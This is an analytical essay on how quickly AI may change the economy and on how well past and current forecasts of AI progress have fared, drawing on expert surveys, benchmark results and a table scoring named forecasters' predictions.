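Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI now looks too low. It reflects what language models could do in 2023 with little extra software, and Eloundou and colleagues had already put the share at around half once firms build such software. His estimate of how many of those tasks are worth automating came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to train a system for each job, whereas a language model is ready to use. The cost saving is harder to judge, since a large saving on coding led to a much smaller gain in finished software.

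Executives surveyed by Yotzov expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, or nearly 0.5% a year. That is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's, and it would exceed steam's peak contribution to British growth. These expectations may be too high, because firms have been worse at predicting AI's effects than at predicting their own adoption. Late in 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% were. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year as later reported that it had.

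Neither formula includes new products or faster research. Acemoglu expected discoveries made with AI to have little effect within ten years. If the speed-up in mathematics spreads to fields with practical uses, his forecast could be right about office work and still miss most of AI's effect on growth.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that the speed of adoption determines how quickly AI changes the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and habits. Faster progress in methods doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over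 decades.

They argue that caution limits how fast AI can be adopted wherever mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Hospitals can discover such failures only by trying a system on real patients, a few at a time, however much its benchmark scores improve.

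The usual reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help with its own adoption. An agent might read a firm's manuals, clean up its data, write the missing software and train the staff. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of this point, that AI might speed up its own spread by helping firms work out how to use it, as skilled workers did with earlier technologies.

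There are signs that this has begun. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Work that used to need an outside supplier has become cheap enough to do in-house, and fitting software to a firm's own processes is a large part of co-invention. However, the share of organisations that had moved beyond trials of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. If agents made reorganisation easy, smaller firms should gain the most, because they have few specialists.

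New firms can avoid the problem because they have nothing to reorganise. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI helps with the work of starting a business. That evidence comes from applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone. Their historical figures also show that new firms can take a long time to replace older ones. As computers spread, new firms created about 2.8 million American jobs a year while older firms shrank overall. After twenty years, firms founded since 1978 still employed only 42% of workers.

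How much agents can shorten the wait depends on what is holding firms back. Agents could do much of the work of reorganising, but they can't easily supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that a lot of expertise is of this kind. Getting permission to automate is another obstacle, and better models would not remove it. The essay points out that the London Underground still pays its train drivers close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore seems strongest for hospitals, railways and government, and weakest for software and other office work where a firm can try a change and quickly undo it.

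### What slow adoption means for the models

Models improved a great deal in the year or so between the McKinsey surveys of 2025 and 2026, but the share of respondents who saw any effect on profits did not change. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence that models are improving slowly, just as the long wait for gains from computers was poor evidence about the speed of chips.

Developers can also keep building new models even if most firms don't adopt AI. AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year while three-quarters of American firms used no AI, because existing customers are using much more of it. Only a few companies have to adopt AI to speed up AI research, and all of them have excellent data and are run by enthusiasts.

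Slow adoption by ordinary firms could delay the models of the 2030s. If training costs keep rising at their recent rate, software companies and a minority of heavy users may not be able to pay for the largest training runs by then, and investors will not cover the difference indefinitely. Developers would then need customers across most of the economy, and the time ordinary firms take to reorganise would begin to limit how fast the models improve.

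## Expert surveys and the record of forecasts

AI researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2022, and one expert panel thinks AI will probably matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. People who forecast benchmark scores over the past two years were mostly too cautious, especially about mathematics. Forecasts that AI would soon replace particular workers have been much less accurate.

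### What AI researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but usually means a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

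This is evidence against the idea that developers only need to scale up their current methods. But the question did not cover when AGI might arrive, so respondents could have expected it soon from a new method. It's also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Models that reason at length before answering were only a few months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether they were a form of scaling or a new idea.

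Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives the forecast dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the date from the 2023 survey.

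| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 appeared in that period. In the first survey after ChatGPT's release, it was about twelve years earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest published survey, from December 2024. The paper's full title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

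The answers depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date was 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to the extra time adoption takes in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, but Grace calls the two ideas conceptually similar. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same thing in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

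Robin Hanson had noticed a similar inconsistency in an earlier survey. "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" he said in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He concluded that nobody should put much trust in researchers' dates. The direction of change is more informative than the dates, because forecasts for both tasks and occupations moved earlier.

### Ranking AI against electricity

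The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have exceptionally good records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest answers on when advanced AI will arrive, from April and May 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next survey, on catastrophes, crime and regulation.

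One question asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. These are the average probabilities, with the lowest levels combined:

| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
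| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, 18 years after ChatGPT's release. American factories took about twice that long to get large gains from electric power. If the experts are right, AI will take effect much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did.

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. These shifts are modest, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

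The panel's forecasts for AGI are less dramatic. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date was 2050, but the question asked experts to assume that it does happen. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s.

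Such questions are easy to misread. The panel's first report appeared to give experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now has the corrected wording.

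### How forecasts with numbers turned out

The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall, so researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress.

Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test.

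Forecasts made later in 2025 did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores the forecasts he made as a member of the expert panel, alongside other people's. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI passed that level by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

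Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress in percentage points when he should have used the odds of success. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles those odds, so an equally large advance would take a model from 10% to about 20%, not 12%.

The panel made a similar error in the spring of 2026. The best model could then complete software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. If the 80% horizon kept doubling about every four months, as METR's 50% horizon has, it would reach eight hours about six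 months after the May result.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054, according to Todd. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Working with Claude, Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's community certified the proof in November.

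Subject expertise does not seem to have helped much with short-term forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Todd finds that experts underestimated the pace of AI progress since then but did better than superforecasters.

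### People who expected a slowdown

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the best-known early warning, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He didn't say when, but some of his supporting claims can be checked. One was that deep learning had no way to learn a new word from a single definition, as people do. His example was "schmister", a word he made up for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and today's language models easily learn such words from one definition.

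Marcus's main conclusion, that deep learning needs other techniques to reach general intelligence, is still untested. Today's models rely on ordinary software for some jobs, such as checking proofs, and he could fairly point to this. He also quoted François Chollet's narrower claim that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns in 2016–17. That claim could be true, since the largest advances afterwards came in language.

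The 2021 report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, includes a chapter on general AI, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* In it, the panel called transformers a promising tool for building more general systems. The panel also wrote that AI remained "very far" from human common sense and might never acquire it without closer contact with the physical world. This was mainly a judgement about AI in 2021, and the chapter does not forecast a slowdown, so the report does not belong among the failed forecasts. The 2026 report is about AI's arrival in everyday life, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

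In 2019, Robin Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He thought the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones, in which people were also impressed by demonstrations of things computers had never done before. He said AlphaGo was a big step, but no bigger than some earlier steps in computing.

Hanson's reasoning depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is expected to take 200 years. If it requires one great discovery that could come at any time, the chance of that discovery is about half a percent each year, including next year. If it requires thousands of small discoveries, it will take close to 200 years and is very unlikely to come early. But this argument doesn't establish the 200-year figure. Hanson relied on experienced researchers for the view that AI was not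 close, and those researchers have since moved their dates much earlier.

In late 2024, people began to talk of a new wall in AI progress after press reports that larger pre-training runs were yielding less than developers had hoped. Thane Ruthenis (2025) turned this view into detailed predictions in *A Bear Case*, published that March. He expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring only "subtle quality-of-life improvements" and doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics being solved. He also thought reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

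Most of this was wrong, though Ruthenis was partly thinking of models trained with a hundred times more computing power at each step. OpenAI improved its models in other ways, so nobody has really tested what he wrote about pre-training alone. He also said that progress in mathematics might invalidate the rest of his argument. He was too optimistic about FrontierMath, though, which he mostly expected AI to beat by the end of 2025. His claim that reinforcement learning won't generalize much beyond fields with easily checked answers is still unresolved, and METR's finding that models do poorly at research judgement gives it some support.

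### People who expected speed

Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he had given a 10% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050, and in 2020 he moved these dates to 2035 and 2045. He admitted that he chose the exact years by gut feeling. One reason he moved them earlier was that GPT-3 had learned from raw web text, whereas he had expected larger models to need ever more examples labelled by people. He also thought he had underestimated how much research tools would improve. It is too early to score his dates, but his guess that better code generators might become critical tools for programmers was right.

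In Axios' 2019 article *A reality check for AI hubris*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos predicted that deep learning alone could produce another 20 years of advances, and the investor Frank Chen guessed 40. Both forecasts have held so far, but most of each period remains.

Many forecasts of rapid progress set dates that were too early. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent forecasts, and only one of the five that had come due by September was right. The website picks the most prominent forecasts and uses AI models to help check its verdicts, so its score is a poor guide to forecasters in general. Its verdict on Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 also seems doubtful, because the forecast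 is too vague to mark as simply wrong.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years. The number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that hospitals still needed them, but not whether software had become better than them at reading scans.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, described somewhat faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Todd puts the figure at 70 to 90% by mid-2026. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

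In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled people on its own test. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete, and has changed his mind.

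*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
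|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, so stop training them (Hinton) | 2016 | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Deep learning may be approaching a wall (Marcus) | 2018 | Wrong so far |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | 2019 | Wrong |
| Deep learning could bring 20 more years of advances (Domingos) | 2019 | Right so far |
| Human-level AI is at least a century away (Hanson) | 2019 | Open |
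| AGI: 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 (Irpan) | 2020 | Open |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet) | 2022 | Right, with 35 points out of 42 |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk) | 2024 | Wrong |
| Progress is hitting a wall | Late 2024 | Wrong for AI overall; unclear for pre-training alone |
| AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 (Dario Amodei) | 2025 | Too early |
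| GPT-5 and GPT-6 bring only subtle improvements (Ruthenis) | 2025 | Wrong |
| FrontierMath probably beaten by the end of 2025 (Ruthenis) | 2025 | Too early by most of a year |
| AI matches top forecasters in one to two years (Cowen) or 10 to 15 (Silver) | 2025 | Cowen much closer |

The forecasts in this table are a selection, so the number of right and wrong answers on each side means little, and the kinds of error are more useful. People who expected a slowdown usually underestimated what models would be able to do. Those who expected rapid progress were more often wrong about dates, or about what employers and customers would do. Todd suggests adjusting the forecasts of AI company leaders, because what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

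### Current forecasts

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). The ledger lists an earlier forecast from him of five to ten years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

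Legg's lower standard partly explains why his date is so much earlier than the expert panel's. A low standard can't explain Hassabis's early date, because he requires a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Hassabis knows about unreleased models, but he also has a commercial interest in predicting an early date. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and might well give earlier dates now.

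Sceptics have given fewer dates. The ledger lists a forecast by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that human-level AI is about a decade away. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Within about 15 months AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

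### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Accurate forecasts of several benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they appear, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Someone who expected fast progress in general would have predicted FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizons well, so success on all three is closer to one correct forecast than to three.

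Skill at forecasting benchmarks may also not carry over to forecasting the economy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis of forecasts from a tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. Todd similarly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, but he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. However, revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not how much more they produce with it.

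In mathematics, benchmark scores were a better guide than Todd had thought. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but models went from the first to the second within about a year. That is a good reason to take benchmark trends seriously in other fields where a program can check the answer.

Forecasts of AGI are harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues point out that no such forecasts have been settled, so there is no way yet to measure anyone's accuracy. Researchers with similar training at the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A forecaster's success over eighteen months is some evidence of how well they will do over the next eighteen, but whether a forecast for the 2040s proves right also depends on investment, electricity and future discoveries.
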